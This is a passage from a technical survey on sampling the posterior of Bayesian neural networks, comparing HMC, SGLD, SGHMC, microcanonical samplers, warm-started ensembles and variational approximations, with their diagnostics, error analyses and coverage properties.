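|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors. ODIN rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters the input, while the Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training classes.

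HMC beat the deep ensemble on both sets, although its 0.004 lead on CIFAR-100 is too small to matter. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, so they should be easy to recognise as unfamiliar, and the specialised detectors separated them easily. HMC still assigned higher confidence to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 image about one time in eight.

The choice of score may be part of the reason. The researchers used the probability that the averaged forecast gave to its top class. That probability is low when the sampled networks disagree, but also when they all agree that an image is ambiguous, so a score based only on their disagreement would have tested function uncertainty more directly.

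### Did the chains mix?

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted probability on the test set. About 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had an R-hat close to 1, but some had much larger values, up to about 60 in the image classifier and 15 in the text classifier.

The paper's formula leaves out the square root, so its limit of 1.1 is about 1.05 on the usual scale. An output just within that limit has roughly 10 independent draws per chain, or about 30 across the three chains. That is enough to estimate the average forecast to within a fifth of the posterior standard deviation, but far too few to locate the ends of a 95% band. Many outputs had values much closer to 1, so their bands may be better, but we can't tell from the 91 per cent figure alone.

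Nine per cent of the CIFAR-10 outputs is about 9,000 of the 100,000 predicted probabilities. Statisticians discussed them in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum for Stan, a widely used sampling program. One participant objected that the study's limit was looser than both the recommended 1.01 and the 1.05 in Stan's documentation. Because of the missing square root, the limit was actually about as strict as Stan's 1.05. The participant also expected some large values by chance with so many outputs and such short chains, but thought the overall distribution still indicated that the chains had not converged.

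Izmailov and colleagues argue that the chains mixed well where it matters for prediction, and they found that one long chain represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. To see how a chain moved, they took three samples from one chain, 50 iterations apart, and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. The samples sat on three peaks that looked isolated in that plane. Since HMC is extremely unlikely to jump between truly isolated modes, the chain must have travelled between the peaks through dimensions outside the plane.

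They take this as a stronger form of mode connectivity, in which a sampler can travel along some of the paths between solutions. So the narrowing that Di Carlo and colleagues measured along low-loss paths evidently does not completely confine a chain. When Izmailov and colleagues drew the plane through samples from three separate chains, however, the surface looked more regular and symmetric. They concluded that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space.

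Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the study, compared the posterior to a shell of finely veined marble on the Stan forum. The shell is the typical set of the prior, and the veins are the weight settings that classify almost all the training examples correctly. If the veins are fine and evenly spread, each weight on its own has nearly the same distribution as under the prior. Two chains could then follow entirely different veins and still get an R-hat near 1 for most weights, so a good R-hat for a weight would be weak evidence of mixing.

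Hoffman also noted that if copies of the same solutions were the only obstacle, R-hat would have been fine for every prediction, which was not quite the case. The chains must therefore have differed partly in the functions they sampled. Hoffman was not sure that this study or any other had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of such a network, but came away thinking that HMC was "a lot less hopeless" than expected.

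### The objection that the chains favour the wrong solutions

About four years after the study appeared, Lucius Bushnaq published a broader criticism, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Bushnaq argues from singular learning theory that simple functions, which tend to generalise well, occupy a much larger volume of weight space than complicated ones, so the exact posterior should favour them. Ordinary training should therefore do no better than exact Bayesian averaging. Bushnaq says that the HMC ensembles generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, and infers that the sampler must be at fault. He suggests that the chains jump rapidly between basins (regions of good solutions) and so spend too much time in small ones.

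HMC generalised better than SGD on ordinary test data, beating it by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and also doing better on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, so the study does not support the claim that it generalises poorly there. The claim does hold for corrupted images, where even a single SGD network did better than HMC when the corruption was severe. But Bayesian averaging is only guaranteed to be best, on average, if the prior and likelihood describe the problem correctly. Corrupted images come from a different distribution than the training data, so even exact samples from the posterior could do badly on them.

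Jumping between basins would not cause the bias that Bushnaq describes. Suppose a large basin holds 100 times as much probability as a small one. HMC's acceptance test makes moves from the large basin to the small one as frequent as moves back, so if the chain leaves the large basin once in 1,000 iterations, it leaves the small one once in 10. In the long run it spends about 99 per cent of its time in the large basin, however fast it jumps. A small basin gets too much weight if a chain starts there and hardly ever leaves. Bushnaq cites the large R-hat values for some weights as support, but they are a sign of this slow movement, not of frequent jumps.

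Bushnaq is right that agreement between chains in function space does not prove that they sampled the posterior correctly. But the further claim that chains have to mix in weight space is stricter than prediction requires, since a chain can miss equivalent copies of a solution without changing its predictions.

A narrower objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that each image chain ran for only 290 iterations and may have needed longer to reach the regions with the most volume. The researchers tested this by varying the length of the burn-in. On IMDB it made no visible difference. On CIFAR-10 the predictions improved slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations, so they discarded that many. This rules out an obvious drift in the scores, but 290 iterations cannot reveal a change that would take thousands.

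### Testing the released chains

The researchers published their samples, and *Resources*, a page for a 2021 competition, offers the networks for all three data sets, so others could test the chains. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, found that the chains agreed on 90 per cent of the predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60 per cent for certain other data sets. They conclude that even the best available sampling, with an impractical amount of computation, does not represent the posterior faithfully.

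Comparing the chains' predicted classes complements R-hat, which can be large merely because one chain gives a class a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.0003. That difference has little practical importance, whereas a disagreement about the predicted class matters. Each chain averages hundreds of networks, so if all chains had sampled the posterior well, their predicted classes should differ only where two classes are nearly tied. Ten per cent disagreement is a lot by that standard, since the pooled forecast is wrong about equally often. Some of the disagreement may come from having few independent draws per chain, which longer runs would fix. The lower agreement on other data fits the general problem that chains can look converged on inputs resembling the training data and differ elsewhere.

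Sharma and colleagues also conclude that if nobody can sample the full posterior faithfully, Bayesian theory alone doesn't justify putting a distribution over every weight. Across eight data sets and four inference methods, they found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random instead of only some.

Other researchers use the chains as a reference for methods that need less compute. The competition, described in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), judged entries by how closely they matched the HMC samples. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, rebuilt the same network and treated the samples as "ground truth" (their quotation marks). Any error in the chains carries over into such comparisons. If two approximations differ by less than the HMC chains differ among themselves, comparing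 them with the chains cannot show which is closer to the posterior.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, also used the samples to study the posterior's shape, examining correlations between weights separately in each of the three chains. In the image network, weights in small layers near the start were mostly uncorrelated, while weights in the middle were substantially correlated, although those estimates were less certain. Independent Gaussians may therefore approximate the posterior much better in some layers than in others.

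Marek and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 again, this time with data augmentation. Because HMC takes so much computation, they used a small-batch version without an acceptance test, which they describe as approximate and biased. To limit the bias, they chose a very small learning rate and made 10,000 passes through the data for each sample. They also started every sample from new random weights, so the samples were independent. Their experiments on this data set took about 30 million passes, half as many as the original HMC run, but spread over many posteriors.

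With a standard Gaussian prior, the sampled networks reached only 88 per cent accuracy on the training data, and their averaged predictions reached 89 per cent on the test data. A prior that favours confident predictions raised these figures to 99 and almost 94 per cent. Marek and colleagues used the same type of sampler both times, so the improvement suggests that a poorly chosen model of the augmented data contributed to the underfitting, and that sampling error is unlikely to explain most of it.

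## What do the cheaper approximations give up?

The full-data HMC run on CIFAR-10 took about 61 million passes through the training images, which is more compute than almost anyone has. Faster methods estimate gradients from small batches, skip the acceptance test, explore only the area around trained networks, or assume a simple shape for the posterior. Each shortcut changes the distribution that the draws come from, so an uncertainty band can be wrong even after a long run with good diagnostics.

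### Langevin steps on small batches

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned ordinary training into a sampler by adding noise to it. Each step of their method, SGLD, uses a random batch of $n$ of the $N$ training examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\theta) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big) + \eta, \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\varepsilon).$$

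The factor $N/n$ scales the batch's contribution up to the size of the full data set. Without the noise $\eta$, this would be ordinary gradient training, which settles at a peak. The noise keeps the weights moving around the posterior. Its variance is $\varepsilon$, which therefore corresponds to the square of an HMC step size.

SGLD has two sources of error. It has no accept-reject step to correct for the finite step size $\varepsilon$, and its batch gradient differs at random from the full gradient, which adds noise to the intended noise $\eta$. Welling and Teh argue that both errors vanish as the steps shrink, because the intended noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ while the batch noise is proportional to $\varepsilon$. They therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ towards zero during the run, slowly enough that the chain can still travel any distance. In a test with two parameters,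 100 observations and two modes, this gave a very accurate posterior after 10,000 sweeps through the data. But shrinking steps also slow the chain's exploration, so they suggest holding the step size constant once it is small enough, which leaves some error in the samples.

### How large the error is

A single weight with a Gaussian posterior shows how the error depends on the step size. Let the posterior have mean 0 and variance $s^2$, so the gradient of its log density is $-\theta/s^2$, and let $V$ be the variance of the batch gradient around the full gradient. One SGLD step then gives

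$$\theta' = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2s^2}\Big)\theta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi + \eta,$$

where $\xi$ is the batch noise, with variance $V$. Once the chain has settled, $\theta'$ and $\theta$ have the same variance $v$, so

$$v = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2s^2}\Big)^2 v + \frac{\varepsilon^2 V}{4} + \varepsilon
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
v = s^2\,\frac{1+\varepsilon V/4}{1-\varepsilon/(4s^2)}.$$

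The denominator accounts for the error from leaving out the acceptance test, and the numerator accounts for the error from estimating gradients on batches. For small steps the denominator is close to 1, so SGLD inflates the variance by a factor of about $1+\varepsilon V/4$.

Welling and Teh show that $V$, the variance of the minibatch gradient, grows as $N^2/n$. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a gradient variance of 1 per example, $V$ is 25 million. Keeping the error in the sampled variance below 10 per cent requires a step size $\varepsilon < 0.4/V = 1.6\times10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the variance would be more than seven times its correct value and the standard deviation 2.7 times. This error spreads the draws too widely, whereas a chain stuck in one mode makes the uncertainty band too narrow.

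In this example the weight's posterior variance is about $1/N$, or $2\times10^{-5}$. Omitting the acceptance test increases that variance by only 0.02 per cent at $\varepsilon=1.6\times10^{-8}$, so almost all of the error comes from the batches.

In this example, small batches also do not reduce the computation needed for accurate sampling. At the largest step size that meets the 10 per cent limit, the correlation between draws takes 2,500 steps, or five passes through the data, to fall to 0.37. Full-data Langevin sampling with the same 10 per cent error needs about five steps, which is also five passes. Welling and Teh similarly conclude that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, or a whole pass, and say their method is "not a silver bullet". SGLD saves computation mainly while the chain is still moving towards good weights, or when the user tolerates a larger error.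 The narrowest direction also limits the step size, as it does for HMC, so wide directions need far more than five passes.

### Adding momentum

Momentum makes HMC much faster than Langevin steps, but Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that using batch gradients destroys this efficiency. If the sampler uses one batch for a whole trajectory, it accurately follows the posterior for that batch instead of the full dataset, and smaller steps do not help. If it draws a new batch at every step, the errors partly cancel, but they cancel fully only if the batch gradients along the trajectory average to the full gradient.

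When HMC uses minibatch gradients, each step of size $\varepsilon$ adds noise with variance $\varepsilon^2V$ to each momentum. With the numbers from the SGLD example and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the step size of the CIFAR-10 run, that variance is 0.0025 per step. Since a momentum should have a variance of 1, the noise adds as much energy in 400 steps as the momentum started with, and a trajectory in that run had 70,248 steps. Smaller steps reduce the total if each step draws a fresh batch, but holding the added energy to a tenth of the starting kinetic energy would take about 250,000 passes through the data per trajectory, more than three times as many as full-data HMC.

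Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) removes the excess energy with friction. Its momentum update is

$$p \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon C)\,p - \varepsilon\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; 2\varepsilon C - \varepsilon^2\hat V\big),$$

where $\nabla\tilde U$ is the batch gradient of the potential energy, $C$ is the friction and $\hat V$ is an estimate of $V$. The friction slows the momentum at each step, and the added noise makes up the difference, so that the momentum keeps its proper variance. The simplest choice is to set $\hat V$ to zero and use enough friction to swamp the batch noise. The momentum variance is then too large by a fraction of about $\varepsilon V/(2C)$. In the example, keeping this below 10 per cent requires $C=1{,}250$, and the chain then forgets its direction after about 80 steps. It can no longer make the long, directed moves that HMC relies on. This is Betancourt's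 objection to the friction: it replaces coherent motion with diffusion.

Betancourt also tested how the error grows with dimension, using a simple Gaussian problem with 500 observations and batches of 20. As he added dimensions, a smaller step size kept the acceptance probability steady with the full data, but with batches the probability fell quickly, even though both versions used the same amount of computation. His argument is weaker for highly redundant data, where every batch carries nearly the same information, and strongest for models with many parameters relative to the data, which include most neural networks.

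To keep acceptance high, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (Dang, Quiroz and colleagues, 2017) uses the same subsample for the trajectory and its acceptance test, so the trajectory conserves the energy that the test measures. How well this works depends on corrections that reduce the noise in the subsample estimate. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the batch noise of every weight during the run and subtracts it from the injected noise. The method ignores correlations between the noise of different weights, which is safe only if batch noise is a small part of the total. When batch noise becomes too large for some weight, the method increases that weight's mass so that it moves more slowly. Zambon and colleagues checked the draws against exact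 HMC on an artificial classification task and ran the method on networks with more than a million weights.

Betancourt noted that the errors cancel if the sampler goes through all the batches once and then again in reverse order. He saw no gain in this for HMC, because every trajectory would have to use all the data. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024), Paulin, Whalley and colleagues use such sweeps in a Langevin sampler that has no acceptance test and can record draws in the middle of a sweep. They prove that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas with independently drawn batches it shrinks only in proportion to the step size. The proof assumes a posterior with a single, smooth peak. On a logistic regression problem that meets this assumption, a version with an acceptance test gave essentially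 the same calibration but needed steps 100 times smaller.

### Microcanonical sampling

A newer sampler from physics, microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, seemed a better candidate for small batches because it tolerates added noise. It moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient only changes its direction. If $u$ is the direction of travel, a vector of length 1, the motion follows

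$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I-uu^\top)\Big(\frac{1}{d-1}\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,dt + \nu\,dW\Big).$$

The matrix $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so the speed stays at 1. The term $dW$ is random noise and $\nu$ sets its strength. The million-dimensional Gaussian shows why the gradient is divided by $d-1$. On its shell, the gradient has length 1,000, so after the division the direction turns by about 0.001 per unit of distance. A path that turns at this rate follows a circle of radius about 1,000, the same as the shell's.

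With exact motion, the sampler preserves the posterior for any noise strength $\nu$, even zero, whereas HMC must keep redrawing its momentum to reach weight settings with different energies. In practice, the sampler takes finite steps, and each one introduces an energy error. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, applied the method to Bayesian neural networks without the acceptance test. They argue that the test would remove the error from finite steps but force the steps to shrink as the network grows, which would worsen the errors from a bad start and from too few draws. Instead, they adjust the step size until the energy errors match a target. They report runs up to ten times faster than earlier methods based on NUTS, with equal or better predictions. Every step takes two gradient evaluations, so the running time is easier to predict than for NUTS,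 which varies the length of its trajectories.

The methods above still used full-data gradients. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced the injected noise with the noise from mini-batch gradients. They prove that, in the continuous-time limit, this samples the correct distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If it is uneven, the chain generally samples the wrong distribution. For example, with two weights and noise in only one of them, the noise turns the chain when it moves along the noise-free weight, but hardly at all when it moves along the noisy one, because the equation removes any push along the direction of travel. The chain therefore spends too much time moving along the noisy weight.

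Their remedy is preconditioning. They estimate the standard deviation of each weight's gradient with a moving average and rescale the weights so that the noise is about equally strong for all of them. This ignores correlations between weights. It also treats the scales as constant, although they change along the sampling path, because correcting for this exactly would take too much computation.

They tested the samplers on three ten-dimensional targets with known answers, adding artificial noise larger than the gradient. They measured bias as the squared error in the average of $\theta^2$, divided by the variance of $\theta^2$. An average of $M$ independent draws scores about $1/M$, so a value of 0.04 is as bad as having only 25 independent draws. The table covers a Gaussian with very unequal widths and a funnel, which is wide at one end and very narrow at the other.

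| Target | Gradient noise | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, preconditioned | SGLD | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Equal in all directions | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| Gaussian | Unequal across weights | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian | Unequal and correlated | 0.502 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| Gaussian | Also varying with position | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.328 | 0.331 |
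| Funnel | Equal in all directions | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Funnel | Unequal across weights | 0.283 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Funnel | Unequal and correlated | 0.453 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Funnel | Also varying with position | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.241 | 0.218 |

Uneven noise made the plain version worse than SGLD in several cases, and preconditioning removed most of that bias. Preconditioning helped less on the third target, the curved Rosenbrock function. The preconditioned sampler scored 0.070 there under correlated noise, against 0.074 for SGLD, and it was no better than the plain version under noise that varied with position. With full-data gradients, the bias on the Gaussian was 0.0001, about 30 times smaller than the best small-batch result and hundreds of times smaller than any result under uneven noise. The artificial noise was deliberately harsh, so real batch noise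 may do less damage.

On small regression networks, the preconditioned sampler nearly matched its full-data counterpart on two of three data sets when both made the same number of passes through the data. Its log predictive density was 0.633 against 0.665 for aerofoil noise, and 0.221 against 0.226 for bicycle rentals. On the third data set, the energy use of buildings, a clear gap remained, with 2.02 against 2.20, although the paper describes the gap as closed. SGHMC was far behind on two of the three.

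With preconditioning alone, the chains became unstable on a network with 428,000 weights, so the researchers added a rule that cancels any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. The rule resembles an acceptance test but does not preserve the posterior. Unlike a Metropolis test, which sometimes accepts a step with a large energy error, this rule always cancels it, so it could keep a chain out of narrow regions that hold real probability.

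### Starting chains from trained networks

After finding that chains started from random weights often fail, Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a deep ensemble first and start one chain from each of its networks, a method called a Bayesian deep ensemble. Paulin and colleagues measured one reason this helps. In a small image classifier, the largest curvature of the log posterior reached 30 million at random weights and was much lower at trained ones, so a chain that starts from a trained network can take larger steps. Paulin and colleagues start their chains from averages of the weights over the last few passes of training, which tend to lie in especially flat regions.

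A trained network sits near a peak of the density, while most of the probability lies further out, so the chain still needs a warm-up. The 2025 version by Sommer and colleagues uses 50,000 steps for warm-up and tuning and 10,000 for sampling. Each chain then explores the region around its starting network. Many short chains can do this in parallel, which is much faster than running one chain until it moves between solutions.

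Paulin and colleagues restrict exploration with a penalty that pulls every weight towards its starting value with a standard deviation of 0.14, and with hard limits six standard deviations from that value. In directions that the training data do not constrain, the exact posterior keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, so the penalised version is only a seventh as wide. The function band far from the data can then be too narrow. They report R-hat values close to 1 for the average training loss, but the chains they compared all sampled around the same trained network. The agreement between chains is therefore evidence about the restricted distribution, not the full posterior. They acknowledge that the two distributions can differ greatly, and they use several starting points to reduce the problem.

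### Why the starting points decide the weights of the modes

Suppose the posterior has several modes that give different functions. Let mode $j$ hold a share $\pi_j$ of the posterior probability and give the forecast $p_j(y\mid x)$. The exact forecast is

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(y\mid x).$$

Bayesian deep ensembles normally average all draws from all chains equally. If training ends in mode $j$ with probability $q_j$ and the chains never switch modes, the forecast approaches

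$$\sum_j q_j\,p_j(y\mid x)$$

as the number of chains grows. The posterior share $\pi_j$ depends on the volume and density of the mode, and $q_j$ depends on which random starts the training algorithm leads there. There is no reason why they should be equal, and adding chains only gives a better estimate of $q_j$.

In the earlier example, half of the posterior consists of functions around $m$ and half of functions around $m+0.1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. If only one in ten of the ensemble's training runs ends in the upper group, the ensemble's average prediction is $m+0.01$ instead of $m+0.05$. Its 95% function band runs from about $m-0.06$ to $m+0.12$, while the exact band runs from $m-0.05$ to $m+0.15$. The ensemble's band therefore misses a true value of $m+0.13$, which the exact band contains.

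This matters less if large networks have one connected set of solutions. Equivalent copies of a solution are no problem either, since they give the same forecast. Sommer and Rügamer suggest compressing the stored draws into a smaller, reweighted set, which could counter an imbalance between modes. They also recommend weighting draws when averaging them, although weights based on predictive performance have the same drawback as stacking.

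### Results on larger networks

Small-batch samplers with warm starts now run on networks with tens of millions of weights. The table gives results for two image classifiers from the 2026 study by Sommer and colleagues and one from Paulin and colleagues. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Cyclical SGLD repeatedly raises its step size to move to a new region, then lowers it to sample there.

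| Network and data | Weights | Method | Log predictive density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% |
| | | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% |
| | | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% |
| | | Microcanonical, preconditioned | −0.260 | 91.35% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.88% |
| | | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.78% |
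| | | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.38% |
| | | Microcanonical, preconditioned | −0.771 | 77.32% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One trained network | −0.548 | 87.34% |
| | | One network, averaged weights | −0.562 | 89.43% |
| | | Symmetric-sweep Langevin | −0.309 | 89.79% |

All the samplers had a better log predictive density than the deep ensembles, and the gap was large for the vision transformer. The samplers differed much less from one another, and on CIFAR-10 cyclical SGLD, an older method, matched the new microcanonical sampler. So the results are good evidence for sampling around trained solutions but don't strongly favor any particular sampler. The microcanonical sampler did have a practical advantage in a language model with 10.8 million weights. It improved on the trained networks across initial step sizes that differed by a factor of up to 10,000, while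 SGHMC failed badly when the step size was wrong.

The network with 73 million weights had the calibration error of 0.005 mentioned at the beginning. The baselines were single networks, with errors of 0.015 for ordinary training and 0.014 for averaged weights. Paulin and colleagues did not test ensembles at this size, but they compared sampling with equally large ensembles on three smaller tasks, using networks of around a million weights. Sampling gave slightly better accuracy and considerably better calibration on those tasks. The large run made 30 passes through the data for training and then 60 for sampling. They point out that its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the HMC run with 61 million passes, but their network had about 270 times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show which sampler came closer to its posterior.

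Sommer and Rügamer list these three cases in a table to show that sampling scales. They add a fourth, a version of the language model Llama 3 in which a sampler covered 218 million of the 8 billion weights. Sampling raised the score for recognising unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but slightly worsened the loss on English text, from 4.20 to 4.40. For a small network trained on the aerofoil data, they report that a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 draws, and took longer to train even on ten processor cores. So, at least on that small problem, the samplers' advantage does not come only from using more computation.

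These researchers advocate sampling. Sommer and Rügamer call it "the new future of Bayesian deep learning", and both worked on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 studies of warm-started chains. Paulin and colleagues also tested a sampler they designed themselves. The researchers do report drawbacks, for example that predicting with many stored networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one. But they compare methods by scoring forecasts on held-out data, and they don't check the width of the function band against a reference posterior. Errors from wrong mode weights or restricted exploration could therefore leave the scores in the table largely unchanged.

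### Simple shapes and the gap between clusters

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation avoid long chains by assuming a shape for the posterior, usually a Gaussian. Variational inference fits the Gaussian by minimizing a measure of how much it differs from the posterior. The Laplace approximation centres it on a trained network's weights and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior there. To save memory, both often treat the weights as independent of one another, which is called a mean-field or diagonal approximation.

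Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that assuming independent weights can prevent a network from being uncertain enough between two groups of inputs. Their result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, then at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the function variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. When the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it cannot exceed about 0.14 at those points, however far apart the inputs are.

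A network with three hidden units shows what goes wrong. Let $h$ be the ReLU function and

$$f(x) = v_1 h(x+1) + v_2 h(x) + v_3 h(x-1).$$

If the outgoing weights are $(a, -2a, a)$ for a random number $a$, the function is a triangle of height $a$ between $-1$ and $1$ and zero everywhere else. It is uncertain inside this interval and certain outside it, as it should be when all the data lie outside. The contributions of the three weights cancel outside the interval only because the weights vary together. If they were independent with the same variances, the function's variance at $x=1$ would be eight times that of $a$ instead of zero. An approximation with independent weights can fit the data there only by making the weights vary less, which also removes the uncertainty inside the interval.

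The theorem concerns the assumed shape, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot help. It also applies to diagonal Laplace approximations. A full Gaussian keeps the correlations, but its covariance matrix is too large to store for a big network. Foong and colleagues proved an even stricter limit for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches units off at random and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty. With dropout, the variance at any point between two inputs can never exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

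To check whether the model itself implied such low uncertainty, they compared the methods on two clusters of points, using a network with 50 hidden units. HMC gave almost the same answer as a Gaussian process, which is the exact limit of such a network as its width goes to infinity. Both were far more uncertain between the clusters than near them, while variational inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data. Sampling error cannot explain the difference in this case, so it comes from the approximations.

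The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, independent weights can produce any continuous mean and variance function, but the fitting procedure may not find such a solution. In the experiments, variational inference often remained overconfident between clusters in deeper networks too. It can still score well on average despite this overconfidence when the test data come from the same source as the training data, as it did on calibration in the CIFAR-100 comparison.

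### How close the approximations come to HMC

Izmailov and colleagues also compared their HMC samples with methods that need less computation, using the same ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and repeated the comparison on artificially corrupted images. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so 0 means identical probabilities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which shows how closely another method could reasonably be expected to match HMC.

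| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
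| One network trained by SGD | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The small-batch samplers came closest to HMC, but deep ensembles, which are not designed to sample the posterior, were almost as close as SGLD. Variational inference, which is designed to approximate the posterior, was further away than the ensembles. On ordinary images, the best sampler's agreement with HMC was only 1.3 percentage points below the HMC chains' agreement with each other. On corrupted images the gap was 5 points, which suggests that the methods differ most where the training data are least informative.

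Matching HMC more closely did not improve predictions on the corrupted images. SGLD classified 78.8 per cent of them correctly, the deep ensemble 77.0 per cent and HMC only 70.9 per cent. The cyclical sampler, which matched HMC best, was less accurate than both SGLD and the ensemble. An error in the approximation can therefore improve accuracy when the test data differ from the training data, so accuracy on such images is a poor measure of how well a method samples the posterior.

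Calibration also doesn't reliably show how close an approximation is to HMC. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, deep ensembles and variational inference had the best-calibrated probabilities, although both were more confident than HMC. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, but its confidence levels were distributed more like HMC's.

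## Would a perfectly sampled band contain the true function?

Most of the errors described so far come from a sampler or from an approximation used in its place. Unlimited independent draws from the exact posterior would remove them, leaving a function band that depends only on the data, the prior and the noise model. If the true function is drawn from the prior and the noise model is right, a 90% band contains the true function 90% of the time. But that rate is an average over many true functions, and the band can contain a particular one almost always or almost never.

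### Why the band is right on average

Take an experiment with two steps. Draw random weights from the prior, which gives a true function $f^*$, and then generate a training set $\mathcal{D}$ from $f^*$ with the noise that the likelihood describes. Bayes' rule gives two ways to write the probability of the pair:

$$p(f)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid f) \;=\; p(\mathcal{D})\,p(f\mid\mathcal{D}).$$

The left side follows the order of the experiment. The right side gives the same distribution of pairs, but with the data drawn first and the function then drawn from the posterior. So among all repetitions that produce the same training set, the true functions follow the posterior for that set.

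Now let $B(\mathcal{D})$ be the 90% function band at some input $x$. It holds 90 per cent of the posterior by construction, so

$$P\big(f^*(x)\in B(\mathcal{D})\mid\mathcal{D}\big)=0.9$$

for every training set. Averaging over training sets leaves 0.9, which completes the proof.

The argument holds for any number of weights and observations. Simulation-based calibration relies on the same fact.

A real problem has only one true function. Let $C(f)$ be the share of training sets for which the band contains $f(x)$ when the true function is $f$. The result then reads

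$$\int C(f)\,p(f)\,df = 0.9.$$

This fixes the average of $C(f)$ but not its individual values, which can be close to 1 for typical functions and close to 0 for unusual ones.

### How the prior pulls the band away from the truth

An example with one unknown number $\theta$ shows how much coverage can vary. The prior on $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are one measurement $y$ with a noise standard deviation of 1. The posterior has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, so the 90% band is $y/2 \pm 1.16$.

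| True value of $\theta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% band | 98% | 91% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 90 per cent. Values beyond $\pm 3$ have a total prior probability of only 0.3 per cent, so their poor coverage hardly affects the average.

Coverage falls because the posterior mean moves every measurement halfway towards zero. If $\theta$ is 3, the centre of the band is 1.5 on average, and the band extends only 1.16 to either side. The band's width allows for some bias, because the posterior variance of 0.5 is the sum of 0.25 for the noise in the estimate and 0.25 for the squared bias averaged over the prior. But at $\theta=3$ the squared bias is 2.25, nine times that average.

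With 100 measurements instead of one, coverage at $\theta=3$ rises to 89 per cent. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this to regular models with a fixed number of parameters, where the data eventually outweigh the prior and coverage approaches the stated level.

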